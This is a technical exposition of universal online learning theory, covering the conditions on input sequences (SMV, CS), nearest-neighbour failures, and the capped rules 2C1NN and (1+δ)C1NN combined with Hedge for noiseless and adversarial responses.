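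The doubling sequence takes the value $k$ from round $2^k$ to round $2^{k+1}-1$, so it begins 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3. By round $T$ it has visited $\lfloor \log_2 T \rfloor + 1$ points, and therefore at most that many cells of any partition, so it satisfies SMV. To check CS, let $A_k$ be the set of integers from $k$ upwards. These sets shrink to the empty set, but the sequence stays in $A_k$ from round $2^k$ on, so $\hat\mu(A_k) = 1$ for every $k$ and CS fails. With noiseless responses, a learner that memorises each response makes at most one error per value, or at most 14 in 10,000 rounds. If the learner stops receiving responses, the sequence eventually moves on to values whose responses it has never seen, and never returns to the earlier ones.

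The counting sequence of inputs 1, 2, 3, … violates SMV because, if each integer has its own cell, the sequence visits $T$ cells in $T$ rounds. Every rule fails on this sequence for some noiseless responses.

The number of distinct points alone does not determine whether CS holds, since the doubling sequence violates it with 14 points and the uniform sequence satisfies it with 10,000. But on a countable input space, SMV means that the number of distinct points is almost surely $o(T)$, because the partition into single points is the finest.

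Both inclusions are strict on every infinite input space. Let $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ be distinct points in the space. A doubling sequence on these points instead of the integers satisfies SMV but not CS. An i.i.d. sequence that takes the value $z_i$ with probability $2^{-i}$ satisfies CS, by the same argument as for the uniform sequence, but it almost surely visits every $z_i$, which violates FS. On a finite space, every sequence satisfies FS, so the three conditions are equivalent.

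### Where the classical assumptions fit

An input sequence is stationary if the joint distribution of any fixed number of consecutive inputs does not depend on when they begin. It has convergent relative frequencies if, for each measurable set, the fraction of inputs in the set almost surely converges, possibly to a random limit. For example, tossing a coin once and repeating the result forever gives a stationary sequence whose fraction of heads is 0 or 1, depending on the toss. A stationary sequence is ergodic if its long-run averages are not random in this way.

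Every i.i.d. sequence is stationary ergodic. Every stationary sequence, ergodic or not, has convergent relative frequencies, by Birkhoff's ergodic theorem. Hanneke proved that all sequences with convergent relative frequencies satisfy CS. His argument has three steps:

1. Let $\pi_m(A)$ be the average, over the first $m$ rounds, of the probability that the input is in $A$. Each $\pi_m$ is a probability measure.
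2. If the relative frequency of $A$ converges, then $\pi_m(A)$ converges to $\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu(A)]$, because frequencies are bounded.
3. By the Vitali–Hahn–Saks theorem, if probability measures converge on every measurable set, their limit is also a probability measure. Under a probability measure, the probabilities of sets that shrink to the empty set tend to zero, which is CS.

The third step requires the relative frequency of every set to converge. The counting sequence does not meet this condition. The relative frequency of the integers $t$ whose $\lfloor \log_2 t \rfloor$ is even (1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31 and so on) keeps oscillating between about 1/3 and 2/3, although that of each finite set tends to 0 and that of the even numbers to 1/2.

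CS also covers sequences whose frequencies never converge. For example, a sequence that alternates between two points in growing blocks satisfies CS, and even FS. A less artificial example is a stream of spam and genuine messages whose order is fixed in advance, with the proportion of spam constantly changing. Each kind of message is drawn independently from its own distribution. The upper frequency of any set $A$ is then at most the sum of its probabilities under the two distributions, so CS holds even if the proportion of spam has no limit. Ryabko (2006) studied inputs of this kind, and Hanneke notes that they satisfy CS.

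A rule that works for i.i.d. inputs can fail on other inputs that satisfy CS. Hanneke shows this for the nearest-neighbour rule with noiseless responses and a learner that stops training. His inputs lie between 0 and 1 and come in epochs, each far longer than all earlier ones together. In each epoch, most inputs are uniform draws from one half of the interval, and a share that shrinks to zero falls on a fine grid in the other half. The target function has one value on the grid points and another everywhere else. At the end of an epoch, the grid points far outnumber the older random points in their half, so the rule predicts the grid value almost everywhere there. When the random draws return to that half, nearly all the rule's predictions are wrong. The inputs satisfy CS because the upper frequency of a set is at most twice its length.

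### The optimist's argument

Each of these assumptions excludes some sequences on which learning would be possible, so one can ask for the weakest assumption that still allows a guarantee. If a theorem guarantees that some rule is universally consistent under every input sequence with a certain property, then every sequence with that property is learnable, because that rule learns it. Learnability is therefore the weakest possible assumption for such a theorem. Hanneke's "optimist's decision theory" is based on this reasoning. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) applies it, under the name "optimist's assumption", to learners that compete only with functions from a given class.

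The argument justifies the assumption but does not prove that an optimistically universal rule exists. Such a rule also need not be the best choice for every target function. Under the counting sequence, a rule that always guesses the parity of the input makes no errors if the responses are parities, while a memorising rule may err in every round. Neither rule is universally consistent under this sequence, but a user with good reason to expect parities should prefer the parity rule.

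A more practical objection is that nobody can check the assumption. A test is a sequence of functions, one for each $n$, that read the first $n$ inputs and output 1 for "satisfies the condition" or 0 for "violates it", possibly with some randomness. It is consistent if the probability of the correct output tends to one for every input sequence. No test for learnability is consistent on an infinite input space. Hanneke's proof defeats any given test with a sequence built in stages:

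1. Repeat one fixed point until the test outputs 1 with probability above one half.
2. Show a new point in every round until it outputs 0 with probability above one half.
3. Return to the first step.

If the first step never ends, the sequence visits only finitely many points, but the probability of output 1 never rises above one half. If the second step never ends, the sequence violates SMV, but the probability of output 0 never rises above one half. If the steps alternate forever, the output does not converge. The test is therefore inconsistent in all three cases. The same construction works for FS, CS and SMV, because a sequence that stays in the first step satisfies all three conditions and one that stays in the second satisfies none. Blanchard and colleagues state the result for FS. On a finite space, a test that always outputs 1 is correct.

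One possible test outputs 1 whenever fewer than 1% of the inputs so far were new. The construction repeats its first point up to round 101, when the test outputs 1, and introduces a new point in round 102, which changes the output to 0. It then repeats an old point up to round 201, and so on. The sequence has a new point every 100 rounds, so it violates SMV, but the output keeps returning to 1.

On uncountable spaces such as $[0,1]$, Hanneke points to a simpler reason. Suppose we draw a uniform sequence once and treat the resulting list as a fixed input sequence. The uniform sequence satisfies CS, but the fixed list violates SMV because a partition can give each listed point its own cell. The data are the same in both cases, so no test can tell them apart. No test can confirm that inputs are i.i.d. either, so the classical assumption is no easier to check.

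Where an optimistically universal rule exists, a designer can use it without testing the inputs, because wherever it is not universally consistent, no other rule is either. But such a rule does not always exist. For a learner that stops training after $n$ examples, Hanneke proved that on spaces such as $[0,1]$ no single rule succeeds even under all inputs with convergent relative frequencies. The designer of such a learner must assume something more specific about the inputs and choose a rule that suits that assumption.

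## Noiseless responses with a bounded loss

If the responses are noiseless and the loss is bounded, an input sequence is learnable exactly when it satisfies SMV, and a single rule learns all such sequences. This holds for inputs from any separable metric space and for any bounded near-metric loss on a separable value space with at least two values. The same input sequences are therefore learnable whether the responses are spam labels under the 0-1 loss or numbers between 0 and 1 under squared error.

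Hanneke proved that SMV is necessary. In *Open Problem*, he offered $1,000 for settling whether it is also sufficient, and $5,000 for settling whether an optimistically universal online rule exists. A solution for $d$-dimensional Euclidean space was enough to win either prize. A year later, Blanchard (2022) answered yes to both questions in *Universal Online Learning*.

### One coin per cell

Suppose that an input sequence violates SMV. Then there are a partition and a number $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, with positive probability, the number of visited cells exceeds $\varepsilon T$ for arbitrarily large $T$. Hanneke turns this partition into a target function that the learner cannot predict:

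1. Choose two different values, $y_0$ and $y_1$.
2. Before the first round, toss a fair coin for each cell, and let $f^*$ equal $y_0$ or $y_1$ on the whole cell according to the result.
3. When the inputs first enter a cell, the earlier responses carry no information about its coin. Whatever value $\hat y$ the learner predicts, its expected loss is

$$\frac{\ell(\hat y, y_0) + \ell(\hat y, y_1)}{2} \ \ge\ \frac{\ell(y_0, y_1)}{2c},$$

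where $c$ is the constant in the triangle inequality, which equals 1 for a metric loss.

Under the 0-1 loss, each first visit thus adds half an error in expectation. The number of first visits equals the number of visited cells, so the expected average loss is at least $\varepsilon\,\ell(y_0,y_1)/(2c)$ for arbitrarily large $T$. Because the loss is bounded, Fatou's lemma gives the same lower bound for the expected long-run average loss, which is therefore positive. This expectation is over the coin tosses, so at least one outcome gives a function on which the rule is not consistent. The function is measurable because it is constant on each of countably many measurable cells. The argument applies to every rule, including one built for this sequence, so the sequence is not learnable.

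In the counting sequence $X_t = t$, no input repeats, so any list of labels is a function of the inputs. The labels can therefore be coin tosses, which no rule can learn to predict, even though the responses are noiseless. The uniform sequence never repeats an input either, but there $f^*$ cannot depend on which points will be drawn.

On a countable input space, SMV is also sufficient, because a rule that memorises every response errs at most once per distinct point, and SMV makes the number of distinct points $o(T)$. Under the 0-1 loss, this rule's guarantee is within a factor of two of the best possible, since for every rule some labelling causes errors on at least half of the distinct points in expectation. Memorising also works for any deterministic input sequence that satisfies SMV, because a partition can give each point in the sequence its own cell. The case of random inputs from an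 uncountable space remained open. On the uniform sequence, for example, inputs almost surely never repeat, so a rule has to generalise from one point to another.

### Where nearest neighbour fails

The obvious way to generalise is to copy the response of the nearest earlier input. Blanchard and Cosson (2021), in *Universal Online Learning with Bounded Loss*, proved that on the real line this rule learns every finite union of intervals under every learnable input sequence. The main case is a threshold $a$, with label 1 above it and 0 below. The line splits into cells: the point $a$ itself and, on each side of it, the points at a distance between $2^i$ and $2^{i+1}$, for every integer $i$. If an earlier input lies in the same cell as the new one, the two are less than $2^i$ apart. The nearest neighbour is at least as close, and the new input is at least $2^i$ away from $a$, so the nearest neighbour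 is on the same side of $a$ and has the same label. The rule therefore errs only when an input is the first in its cell, which happens rarely under SMV.

SMV is needed even for a single threshold. If $X_t = (-1/3)^t$ and the threshold is at zero, the nearest neighbour of each input is the previous input, which lies on the other side of the threshold, so the nearest neighbour rule errs in every round after the first. The sequence violates SMV because it visits a new point each round in a fixed order.

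The step from one threshold to finitely many intervals is easy, because an error on a union of sets is also an error on at least one of the sets. For infinitely many sets this no longer suffices, since infinitely many vanishing error rates can add up to one that does not vanish. Blanchard exploits this with a target function that equals 1 on the dyadic fractions (whole numbers divided by a power of two) and 0 everywhere else on $[0,1]$. His inputs come in blocks, with block $k$ starting at round $n_k = \lfloor k(1+\ln k)\rfloor$:

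1. The block opens with a random dyadic fraction $D_k$, drawn uniformly from those that have the denominator $2^{k^2}$ in lowest terms.
2. The other inputs of the block converge to $D_k$. The first lies within $2^{-n_k}/4$ of it, and each one is four times as close as the one before.
3. A random offset ensures that, with probability one, none of these other inputs is dyadic.

Within a block, the nearest neighbour of each later input is $D_k$, because the preceding input is three times as far away. In all but finitely many blocks, the inputs from earlier blocks are farther away still. The rule therefore predicts 1 for the rest of the block and is wrong every time. Since the blocks grow longer, roughly like $\ln k$, the error rate tends to 100%. The first 10,000 rounds contain 1,232 blocks, so nearest neighbour errs in at least about 88% of those rounds. A rule that always predicts 0 errs in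 only about 12% of them, and its error rate tends to zero.

Yet the input sequence is learnable. The denominators grow so quickly that each non-dyadic input, taken by itself, is almost uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$. Because the blocks are independent, a law of large numbers shows that the relative frequency of every measurable set converges to its length. The sequence therefore satisfies CS, which implies SMV.

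A vote among more neighbours does not solve the problem. Blanchard shows that the $k_n$-nearest-neighbour rule fails on some learnable sequence in $[0,1]$ whenever, for some $\delta > 0$,

$$k_n = o\!\left(\frac{n}{(\ln n)^{1+\delta}}\right).$$

This range includes $k_n = \sqrt n$, which works for i.i.d. data even with noise. To make such a rule fail, the construction starts each block with a cluster of dyadic fractions large enough to supply every vote, then adds a much longer run of non-dyadic inputs. The relative frequencies converge only if the cluster's share of the block tends to zero, which limits the cluster's size and hence the range of $k_n$. The theorem does not cover slightly larger choices such as $n/\ln n$.

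### A cap on reuse

In Blanchard's process, nearest neighbour fails because it can copy the response of one unrepresentative point any number of times. His remedy is to let the rule copy each point at most twice. The resulting rule, 2C1NN (2-capped 1-nearest-neighbour), keeps a list of available points and starts with an arbitrary prediction in round 1. In each later round it does the following:

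1. If the input has occurred before, it repeats the remembered response and leaves the list unchanged.
2. Otherwise, it finds the closest available point and predicts that point's response.
3. If this was the second time it copied that point, it deletes the point from the list.
4. It adds the new input to the list, together with the true response once this is known.

In the following run, the label is 1 at the input 0.5 and 0 everywhere else, and the inputs approach 0.5 as in Blanchard's process.

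| Round | Input | True label | Point copied by 2C1NN | 2C1NN predicts | Nearest neighbour predicts | Change to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | adds 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 (error) | 0 (error) | adds 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 (error) | 1 (error) | adds 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 (error) | 1 (error) | adds 0.54, deletes 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 1 (error) | adds 0.51 |
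| 6 | 0.5025 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 1 (error) | adds 0.5025 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, from memory | 1 | 1 | none |

2C1NN makes three errors because of the point 0.5, one when the point first appears and two when the rule copies its response. Nearest neighbour would keep making errors for as long as the inputs kept approaching 0.5. For the same reason, 2C1NN makes at most three errors per block in Blanchard's process, and its error rate tends to zero because the blocks grow.

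The list never becomes empty, since each new input adds one point and removes at most one. At least half of all distinct inputs stay available, because each deletion uses up two copies. With a cap of one, the list would contain only the latest new input, so the rule would err half the time on the uniform sequence with a threshold at 1/2. Any cap of two or more gives an optimistically universal rule.

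### From many errors to many cells

The proof that 2C1NN learns every SMV sequence begins with two labels and simple sets. Blanchard shows that the rule learns each ball, meaning the function that equals 1 within some distance of a given point and 0 elsewhere. The argument for thresholds above does not carry over directly, because the rule may have deleted the nearest points. For inputs in $[0,1]$, a threshold at 1/2 and a cap of four, his proof goes roughly as follows:

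1. Link each new input to the point it copied. On either side of the threshold, the links form separate trees, and each tree (except possibly the one that contains the very first input) starts with an error, because its first point copied a response from the other side.
2. Take the side with at least half of the errors. In at least half of its trees, no point served as a model for more than one input from across the threshold. A deleted point in such a tree has at least three successors in the same tree, so after $T$ rounds some available point lies within about $\log_3 T$ links of the start.
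3. Each later tree of this kind lies closer to the threshold than the earlier ones. But since every input copied its nearest available point, a chain of so few links cannot lead far back towards the earlier trees. From one tree to the next, the distance to the threshold shrinks at least by the factor $1 - T^{-0.63}$.
4. Divide the interval into cells that become narrower towards 1/2, with boundaries at the distances $1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8$ and so on. After enough trees, the distance to the threshold is so small that each further tree reaches a new cell.

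If errors make up a fixed share of the rounds, $m$ errors lead to visits to at least $m/8$ cells once $m$ is large, which would violate SMV. The proof for balls in general metric spaces and a cap of two also follows the links back through the trees, but bounds the distances more carefully.

The next step goes from balls to all measurable sets, and it is here that plain nearest neighbour breaks down. Suppose that 2C1NN learns each of the disjoint sets $A_1, A_2, \ldots$, and let $A$ be their union. An error on $A$ occurs when exactly one of the new input and the copied point lies in $A$. Charge the error to that point, and so to the set $A_i$ that contains it. Now suppose that the errors on $A$ exceed $\varepsilon T$ for arbitrarily large $T$:

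1. For each $i$, there is a round $T_i$ after which the errors charged to $A_i$ very probably stay below a share $\varepsilon/2^{i+1}$ of all rounds. At round $T$, the sets with $T_i \le T$ therefore account for at most $\varepsilon T/2$ errors altogether.
2. The other errors, more than $\varepsilon T/2$ of them, belong to sets with $T_i > T$. Each point accounts for at most three errors, so these sets contain more than $\varepsilon T/6$ distinct inputs.
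3. Before the first round, cut each $A_i$ into pieces so small that the distinct inputs that enter it by round $T_i$ very probably fall into different pieces. The inputs from the second step then lie in more than $\varepsilon T/6$ different cells of one fixed partition, which contradicts SMV.

Without a bound on the loss, a single point could account for all the errors in the second step, and the argument would yield only one visited cell. In Blanchard's process, nearest neighbour learns the indicator of each dyadic fraction, because a point is an interval of length zero, but it does not learn the indicator of the set of all dyadic fractions.

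The family of sets that 2C1NN learns is also closed under complements, since the choice of which point to copy does not depend on the labels. It contains all balls and is closed under countable unions, so in a separable space it contains every measurable set. The proof works for any metric that generates the measurable sets, so a metric that has little to do with the labels can delay learning but not prevent it.

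The theorem does not bound the loss after a given number of rounds, and no such bound follows from SMV alone. For example, SMV holds for a sequence of integers in which about $T/\ln\ln T$ of the first $T$ inputs are new. In that sequence, about 45% of the first 10,000 inputs and 38% of the first million are new. For any learning rule, some labelling leads to errors on at least half of these new inputs in expectation.

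The results above concern strong consistency, in which the average loss tends to zero with probability one. Weak consistency requires only that the expected average loss tend to zero. Blanchard proves that a weakly consistent rule exists exactly when the sequence satisfies the weaker version of SMV, in which the expected number of visited cells is $o(T)$, and that 2C1NN is also optimistically universal for weak consistency. On every infinite input space, more sequences allow weak consistency than strong. For example, the sequence of random blocks of new integers allows weak consistency but not strong.

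### From two labels to any bounded loss

Hanneke showed that, for bounded losses, totally bounded value spaces have the same learnable sequences as classification with two labels, and all other value spaces have the same learnable sequences as classification with infinitely many labels. He also left open whether these two classification problems have the same learnable sequences. Blanchard and Cosson proved that they do by constructing a rule for countably many labels from any rule for two.

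With finitely many labels, one can run the two-label rule separately on each question "is the label $i$?". The combined rule errs only when at least one of these runs errs, so its error rate is at most the sum of theirs. With infinitely many labels, each one still succeeds in the long run, but there is no time by which all of them are reliable.

Blanchard and Cosson therefore ask about random sets of labels. Let $\sigma$ be a set that contains each label independently with probability 1/2, and run the two-label rule on the question "is the label in $\sigma$?". For each candidate label $i$, let $p(i)$ be the probability, over the choice of $\sigma$, that the rule's answer matches whether $i$ is in $\sigma$. If the two-label rule made no errors, $p(i)$ would be 1 for the true label and 1/2 for every other label, because two different labels are both in $\sigma$ or both outside it with probability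 1/2. The new rule predicts a label with $p(i) > 3/4$, if there is one.

Randomizing over the sets provides the missing common time, since for any $\varepsilon$ there is a round after which the two-label rule's error rate stays below $\varepsilon$ for at least 7/8 of the sets. Let $e_t$ be the probability that $\sigma$ is one of these sets and the rule errs on it in round $t$. The true label then has $p \ge 7/8 - e_t$, and every other label has $p \le 5/8 + e_t$, so the threshold of 3/4 separates them whenever $e_t < 1/8$. The average of $e_t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so $e_t \ge 1/8$ in at most a fraction $8\varepsilon$ of the rounds. In practice, the construction takes a lot of computation because it requires a prediction for every subset of the labels observed so far, or about a million subsets for 20 labels.

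2C1NN does not need this computation. It uses only the inputs to choose which earlier response to copy, so it copies from the same round whatever $\sigma$ is. The copied label has $p = 1$ and all others have $p = 1/2$, so the construction gives back 2C1NN.

The last step goes from labels to general values. In a separable value space, some countable list of values comes arbitrarily close to every value. Replace each response by the first value on the list within $\varepsilon$ of it, and treat the position on the list as a label. If 2C1NN copies a response with the correct label, both responses are within $\varepsilon$ of the same listed value, so the loss is at most $2c\varepsilon$. If the label is wrong, the loss is at most $L$, the largest possible loss. The average loss is therefore at most

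$$2c\varepsilon + L \times (\text{error rate on the labels}).$$

The average loss tends to zero because the error rate tends to zero for every $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. For responses between 0 and 1 with absolute error and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.02 plus the error rate. If $L$ is infinite, the bound is useless, although 2C1NN is still used when very large responses are rare.

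Copying an old response is enough here because a noiseless response gives the correct answer for its input. With the noisy spam labels of the i.i.d. section, 2C1NN errs as often as plain nearest neighbour, because both copy a single label. Rules for adversarial responses therefore have to combine many responses, and they use a randomised version of the cap, (1+δ)C1NN, to decide which inputs to group together.

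## Adversarial responses with a bounded loss

Noiseless responses are a special case of adversarial ones, so no rule can be universally consistent against an adversary under an input sequence that violates SMV. It is harder to tell whether SMV is still sufficient, because the learner must combine the responses to many similar inputs, which may be slow to arrive. Hanneke proved in 2022 that CS is sufficient if the loss is a bounded metric. Blanchard and Jaillet then showed that SMV is sufficient for many bounded losses, including the 0-1 loss with finitely or countably many labels and squared error on a bounded interval.

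### A countable list of functions

Hedge needs a finite list of experts. As a first step towards one, Hanneke uses a countable list of functions with the following property: for every measurable function $f$ and every input sequence that satisfies CS, some function $g$ on the list makes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \ell\big(g(X_t), f(X_t)\big)\Big]$$

as small as desired. The function $g$ has to be close to $f$ only on average and only along the sequence. No countable list could come uniformly close to every labelling, because two different labellings are at distance 1 on at least one input.

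The list comes from Hanneke's 2017 paper. For inputs in Euclidean space, one can build it like this:

1. Take all balls with rational centres and radii, and all finite unions of such balls. There are countably many of these sets.
2. Take a countable set of values that comes arbitrarily close to every value, such as the fractions for real responses.
3. Form every function that consists of a default value and a finite series of pairs, each with one of the sets and one of the values. An input gets the value that belongs to the last set containing it, or the default if no set contains it.

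Each function has a finite description, so there are countably many. The proof that they come close to every measurable function uses CS twice. First, suppose that finite unions of balls approximate each of the sets $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ well. The part of their union that lies outside the first $k$ sets shrinks to the empty set as $k$ grows, so under CS its upper frequency tends to zero, and finite unions of balls approximate the whole union too. A similar argument works for complements, so finite unions of balls approximate every measurable set. Second, rounding $f$ to nearby values from the countable set divides the inputs into countably many cells, and CS lets the proof ignore all but finitely many of them.

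For example, let the inputs be uniform on $[0,1]$, and let $f$ equal 1 between $1/(k+1)$ and $1/k$ for odd $k$ and 0 for even $k$, so that $f$ jumps infinitely often near zero. Some function on the list equals $f$ on the first 99 intervals and 0 below $1/100$, so it disagrees with $f$ on at most 1% of the inputs in the long run. The same list works for every CS sequence, so the learner needs no description of the inputs.

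### Hedge in growing blocks

Hanneke's rule introduces the functions $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ on this list one at a time:

1. It divides the rounds into blocks, with $j$ rounds in block $j$. The first block is round 1, the next is rounds 2 and 3, the next is rounds 4 to 6, and so on.
2. At the start of block $j$, it gives equal weight to the first $j$ functions on the list and discards all earlier losses.
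3. Within the block, it runs Hedge on these $j$ functions with the learning rate $\sqrt{8\ln j/j}$.

Round 10,000, for instance, belongs to block 141, in which the rule chooses among 141 functions.

Suppose no loss exceeds 1. Hedge's bound implies that, with probability at least $1 - 1/j^2$, the excess loss in block $j$ over the best of its functions is at most $(1 + 1/\sqrt2)\sqrt{j \ln j}$. Since $\sum_j 1/j^2$ is finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that the bound almost surely fails in only finitely many blocks. There are about $\sqrt{2n}$ blocks up to round $n$, and their bounds add up to order $n^{3/4}\sqrt{\ln n}$.

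A function far down the list does not take part in the early blocks, so a comparison over all $n$ rounds has to leave these out. Hanneke leaves out roughly the first $\sqrt n$ rounds, which cost the learner at most about $\sqrt n$. All later blocks include the first $n^{1/4}$ functions. With probability one, there is therefore a finite, random number $\hat n$ such that for every $n > \hat n$

$$\sum_{t=1}^n \ell(\hat Y_t, Y_t) \ \le\ \min_{i \le n^{1/4}} \sum_{t=1}^n \ell\big(f_i(X_t), Y_t\big) + 19\, n^{3/4}\sqrt{\ln n} + \hat n.$$

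$\hat n$ is random and has no stated upper limit, so this does not give a bound for a given number of rounds. The middle term is also large. Divided by $n$, it stays above the trivial bound of 1 until about 40 million rounds and reaches 0.1 only after about a trillion. The constant 19 is loose, since the leading term of the sum over blocks has a constant of about 1.4. A more serious obstacle to a useful rate is that a good approximation to $f^*$ may be arbitrarily far down the list.

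Universal consistency follows in four steps. Fix a measurable function $f^*$ and an input sequence that satisfies CS.

1. For each $k$, choose a function $g_k$ on the list whose expected long-run average distance from $f^*$ is below $4^{-k}$. By Markov's inequality, the actual long-run distance is below $2^{-k}$ with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, this almost surely holds for all but finitely many $k$.
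2. By the regret bound, the learner's average loss exceeds that of the best of the first $n^{1/4}$ functions by an amount that tends to zero.
3. By the triangle inequality,
$$\min_{i\le n^{1/4}} \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \ell\big(f_i(X_t),Y_t\big) \ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \ell\big(f^*(X_t),Y_t\big) + \min_{i\le n^{1/4}}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \ell\big(f_i(X_t),f^*(X_t)\big).$$
4. Once $n^{1/4}$ exceeds the position of $g_k$ on the list, the last term is at most the average distance between $g_k$ and $f^*$, which in the long run is below $2^{-k}$. Since $k$ can be arbitrarily large, the last term tends to zero.

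The last term in the third step does not contain the responses, so the theorem needs no assumption about them. Hanneke stated it for arbitrary responses, and Blanchard and Jaillet note that the proof extends to adversarial ones.

The third step needs a metric loss. For squared error, the triangle inequality holds only with a factor of 2, so the argument would show merely that the learner loses at most twice as much as $f^*$. Hanneke left squared error as an open question. Blanchard and Jaillet settled it with a less symmetric inequality, which for squares can take the form

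$$(a+b)^2 \le (1+\mu)\,a^2 + \Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big) b^2 \qquad \text{for every } \mu > 0.$$

Here $a$ is the distance from $f^*(X_t)$ to the response and $b$ is the approximation error. The factor on $b^2$ may be huge, but the average of $b^2$ can be made small enough to offset it. The factor on $a^2$ approaches 1 as $\mu$ tends to zero. Similar inequalities hold for all power losses.

### Stationary inputs without ergodicity

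Every stationary sequence satisfies CS, so Hanneke's rule is universally consistent under every stationary input sequence, whatever the responses. Earlier theorems, such as Györfi, Lugosi and Morvai's (1999), required the inputs and responses to be jointly stationary and ergodic. Their rule, like Hanneke's, applied an expert method to a countable family of predictors.

An email account can receive mail that is stationary but not ergodic. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether the account belongs to a business or a private person, and all its messages are then independent draws from the corresponding distribution. However much mail arrives, the learner cannot tell from it what the other kind of account would have received. This does not affect the learner's loss, which depends only on the mail that arrives.

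When the pairs are jointly stationary, a shorter argument removes the ergodicity assumption. On ordinary spaces such as the real line, a stationary process is a random mixture of ergodic ones, so a single rule that succeeds with probability one under each ergodic process also succeeds under the mixture. The larger gain in Hanneke's theorem is that the responses need not be stationary. The owner of the account may change the definition of spam every day, or mark messages to confuse the filter, and the filter still does as well in the long run as any fixed classifier.

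### Why the list fails outside CS

Blanchard and Jaillet point out that no input sequence outside CS has a countable list of this kind. The doubling sequence, in which the input is $k$ from round $2^k$ to round $2^{k+1}-1$, shows why. Given any list of functions from the integers to two labels, assign one function to each integer so that every function is assigned to infinitely many integers, and let $f^*(k)$ be the opposite of the label that the function assigned to $k$ gives it. By the end of round $2^{k+1}-1$, more than half of all inputs have been $k$, so this function has disagreed with $f^*$ in more than half of the rounds. This happens infinitely often for every function on the list, so none of them comes close to $f^*$.

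The same argument works for every sequence that violates CS. For each one, Blanchard and Jaillet construct disjoint sets $B_1, B_2, \ldots$ that replace the integers in the argument. With positive probability, each of these sets at some point accounts for at least a fixed share of the rounds so far.

Hanneke's rule can fail on such sequences even if the responses are noiseless. Suppose that, for each $k$, the inputs in rounds $2^k$ to $2^{k+1}-1$ cycle through $k^2$ new points, and that coin tosses fix each point's label before the start. The number of distinct points grows only like $(\log_2 T)^3$, so SMV holds, and the error rate of a rule that memorises labels tends to zero. In these rounds, Hanneke's rule chooses among at most about $2^{k/2+1}$ functions, far too few for any of them to match much more than half of $k^2$ random labels. Since Hedge's expected loss is never below that of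 its best expert, the rule's error rate tends to 50%.

The doubling sequence can still be learned when the labels are adversarial. A learner can run a separate copy of Hedge for each integer, with the two labels as experts. The input $k$ occurs $2^k$ times, so its copy makes at most $\sqrt{2^k \ln 2/2}$ excess errors in expectation. The first 14 integers fill 16,383 rounds, and their bounds add up to about 180 excess errors, or 1.1% of the rounds. On any countable input space, one copy per point is enough under SMV, because few distinct points appear compared with the number of rounds. On spaces such as $[0,1]$, inputs may never repeat, so a learner has to decide which inputs to group together.

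### Linking similar inputs

Blanchard and Jaillet make this decision with (1+δ)C1NN, a variant of 2C1NN in which most points can serve as a model only once. For each new input, the rule does the following:

1. It finds the closest available point.
2. If no earlier input has copied this point, it links the new input to it.
3. If one input has already copied the point, it tosses a biased coin that shows heads with probability $\delta$. After heads, it links the new input to the point and removes the point from the list. After tails, it removes the point and goes back to the first step.
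4. Once it has made a link, it adds the new input to the available points.

With $\delta = 1$, this is 2C1NN. The links depend only on the inputs and the coins, so an adversary who controls the responses cannot influence the links.

Blanchard and Jaillet proved that, for every $\delta > 0$, the rule that copies responses along these links learns every SMV sequence when responses are noiseless and the loss is bounded. The proof follows the one for 2C1NN but gives a weaker lower bound on the number of visited cells. If the rule errs in a share $p$ of the first $T$ rounds, for arbitrarily large $T$, the inputs visit at least $p\,\delta\,T/1024$ cells of a fixed partition. With $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.0014$, that is about one cell per seven million rounds. This bound is still proportional to $T$, which contradicts SMV.

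This theorem about noiseless responses also helps against an adversary. For any measurable function $f$, the links would be the same if the responses were $f(X_t)$, so the theorem implies that the average distance between the value of $f$ at an input and its value at the linked point tends to zero. Under a metric loss, the same is true for points $u$ links apart, for each fixed $u$. The links form a tree in which each point has at most two successors, so any one link lies on the upward paths of length $u$ from fewer than $2^u$ inputs. The average distance across $u$ links is therefore less than $2^u$ times the average distance across one link.

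### Hedge within groups

The next step is to cut the tree into groups of nearby rounds and to learn one prediction for each group. Let the value space be totally bounded and let $L$ be the largest possible loss. For a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$, Blanchard and Jaillet's rule works as follows:

1. It fixes a finite net of $N$ values such that every value is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them.
2. It sets a horizon $H$ and the coin's probability $\delta$ to
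$$H = \Big\lceil \frac{L^2 \ln N}{2\varepsilon^2}\Big\rceil, \qquad \delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{2H}.$$
3. It links the inputs by (1+δ)C1NN and cuts the tree at every $H$-th level. A group consists of a point just below a cut and all its descendants down to the next cut.
4. It runs a separate copy of Hedge in each group, with the $N$ values as experts and the learning rate $\sqrt{8\ln N/H}\,/L$.

For two labels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the net contains both labels, so $N = 2$. The horizon is $\ln 2/0.02 \approx 34.7$, rounded up to 35, and $\delta = 0.1/70 \approx 0.0014$. The learning rate is about 0.4. In a group of 35 rounds, Hedge makes at most 3.5 more errors in expectation than the better of the two labels, which is $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per round.

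A repeated input joins the group of its first occurrence, but after $H/\varepsilon$ repetitions (350 in the example) it gets a group of its own, on which every fixed function is exactly constant. Without this limit, a single badly linked point could recur often enough to dominate its group.

Hedge's bound for a group with fewer than $H$ rounds is still $\varepsilon H$ in total, so the bound per round grows as the group shrinks. When a round is alone in its group, Hedge has no data on which to base its prediction. This is why $\delta$ has to be small. With $\delta = 1$, the links could form a full binary tree, in which about half of all points are on the last level. A cut just above that level would leave about half of all rounds alone in their groups.

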